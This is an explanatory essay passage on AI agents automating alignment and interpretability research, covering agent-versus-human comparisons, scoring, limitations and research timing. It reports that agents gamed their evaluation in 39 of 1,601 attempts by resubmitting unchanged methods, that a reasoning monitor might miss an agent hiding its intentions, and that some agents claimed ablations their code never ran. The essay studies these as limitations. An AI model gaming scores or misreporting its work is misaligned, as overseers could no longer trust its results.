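AI agents may also shorten studies. An experiment on a network is a computer program, so an agent can write it, run it and read the result, whereas an experiment on a mouse takes weeks whoever designs it. Chenhao Tan, in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls the field a "dream problem" for research agents because most of its experiments need only a model and some computing power, and interventions can test many of its claims.

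The most striking results so far come from a neighbouring field. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes agents that research how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic reports that the agents did better than human researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried a similar approach on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful).

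For each problem, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more, all based on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of these proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one GPU and sent the model to a separate evaluator. The five agents could read one another's results. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked their code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers.

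The score for a benchmark was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model scores 0.4 before training and 0.7 afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five benchmarks, which is lower when progress is uneven. Closing 90% of one gap and 10% of another gives an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of 30%.

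On all ten problems, the agents' top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, taking about six hours on average to do so. Giving agents a human idea as a starting point made no clear difference.

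In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap. The version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after full alignment training closed 72%.

### What the agents have not shown

The human researchers submitted their ideas once and could not revise them, while the agents tried about 150 methods per problem and kept the best. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether they are compared with the average human method or the best one. On deception, Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human methods 20% on average, but that the best automated method was only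 20% better than the best human one.

Agents can only improve a score that someone has defined. Chen and colleagues point out that agents therefore can't address failures too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that some failures may appear only in tasks that last for days. The study did not test whether the improvements persist after further reinforcement learning, and it checked for lost abilities only in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions.

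The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often they resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, which is another way to produce a false positive like the dead salmon result. A monitor caught these cases by reading the agents' reasoning, but it might miss an agent that hid its intentions.

Above all, the agents changed models without having to explain them. Agents are weaker when the task is interpretability itself. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten AI agents a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and asked them to find the best feature for it among the 131,072 in a sparse autoencoder. The best agent scored 65.8 overall, compared with 85.6 for features chosen by experts. On telling the concept apart from similar texts, the best agent score was 92.9, compared with 98.9 for the experts. The gap was wider on steering the model with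 the chosen features, where the best agent score was 31.5 and the experts scored 57.8. The agents designed reasonable comparisons but often misread the measurements.

Explaining circuits is harder still. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that software increasingly finds the relevant parts of a network, but people still do most of the work of explaining what those parts do. Agents are beginning to do more of this work. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes one that selects features to study and refines its explanations of them.

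It is hard to know whether to believe such explanations. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) finds that an agent's apparent agreement with human explanations can hide deeper problems with the evaluation. Chenhao Tan describes agents that claimed to have run ablations when their code contained none. He thinks the bottleneck has moved from running experiments to reviewing them. He is building another agent to do the reviewing, but doesn't yet know how to evaluate that agent either.

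### Basic work now or later

If agents will soon do research much faster, some of it can wait. Suppose a project would take people 24 months, and that in 18 months agents will be able to do the same work ten times as fast. If people wait and leave everything to the agents, the project ends in month 20.4. If they start now and hand over the last six months of work, it ends in month 18.6, but they have worked for 18 months to finish less than two months earlier than if they had waited. This is a good reason to postpone laborious work, such as mapping the circuits of a large model one by one.

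The same reasoning doesn't apply to work the agents themselves need. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods Chen and colleagues' agents proposed were versions of one published technique. On jailbreaks, the agents edited the direction that controls whether a model refuses a request, which researchers including Nanda had identified in 2024. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review in the sycophancy experiment, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they ran each version only once. If human researchers find a new method or mechanism now, every later agent can use it.

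Agents also need a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. They made rapid progress on alignment failures because people had spent years building benchmarks for them. Interpretability has few tests of that quality, and everything scores zero on the ones Gao considers strictest. Working out what an explanation must predict, and which controls it must pass, is basic research that people have reason to do before the agents arrive. Otherwise agents will produce explanations faster than anyone can judge them, or concentrate on applied problems where progress can already be scored.

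Faster research does not by itself favour general findings. If agents made both studies in the calculation six times as fast, the specific one would still give more than twice as many useful months per month of research within the two-year limit. But if Chenhao Tan is right about the bottleneck, research will be limited by the time people have to check findings. Within two years, the faster general study would give 19.6 useful months per finding and the faster specific one 7.3, so the general study would be the better choice even over that short period, as long as its finding took less than about 2.7 times as long to check.
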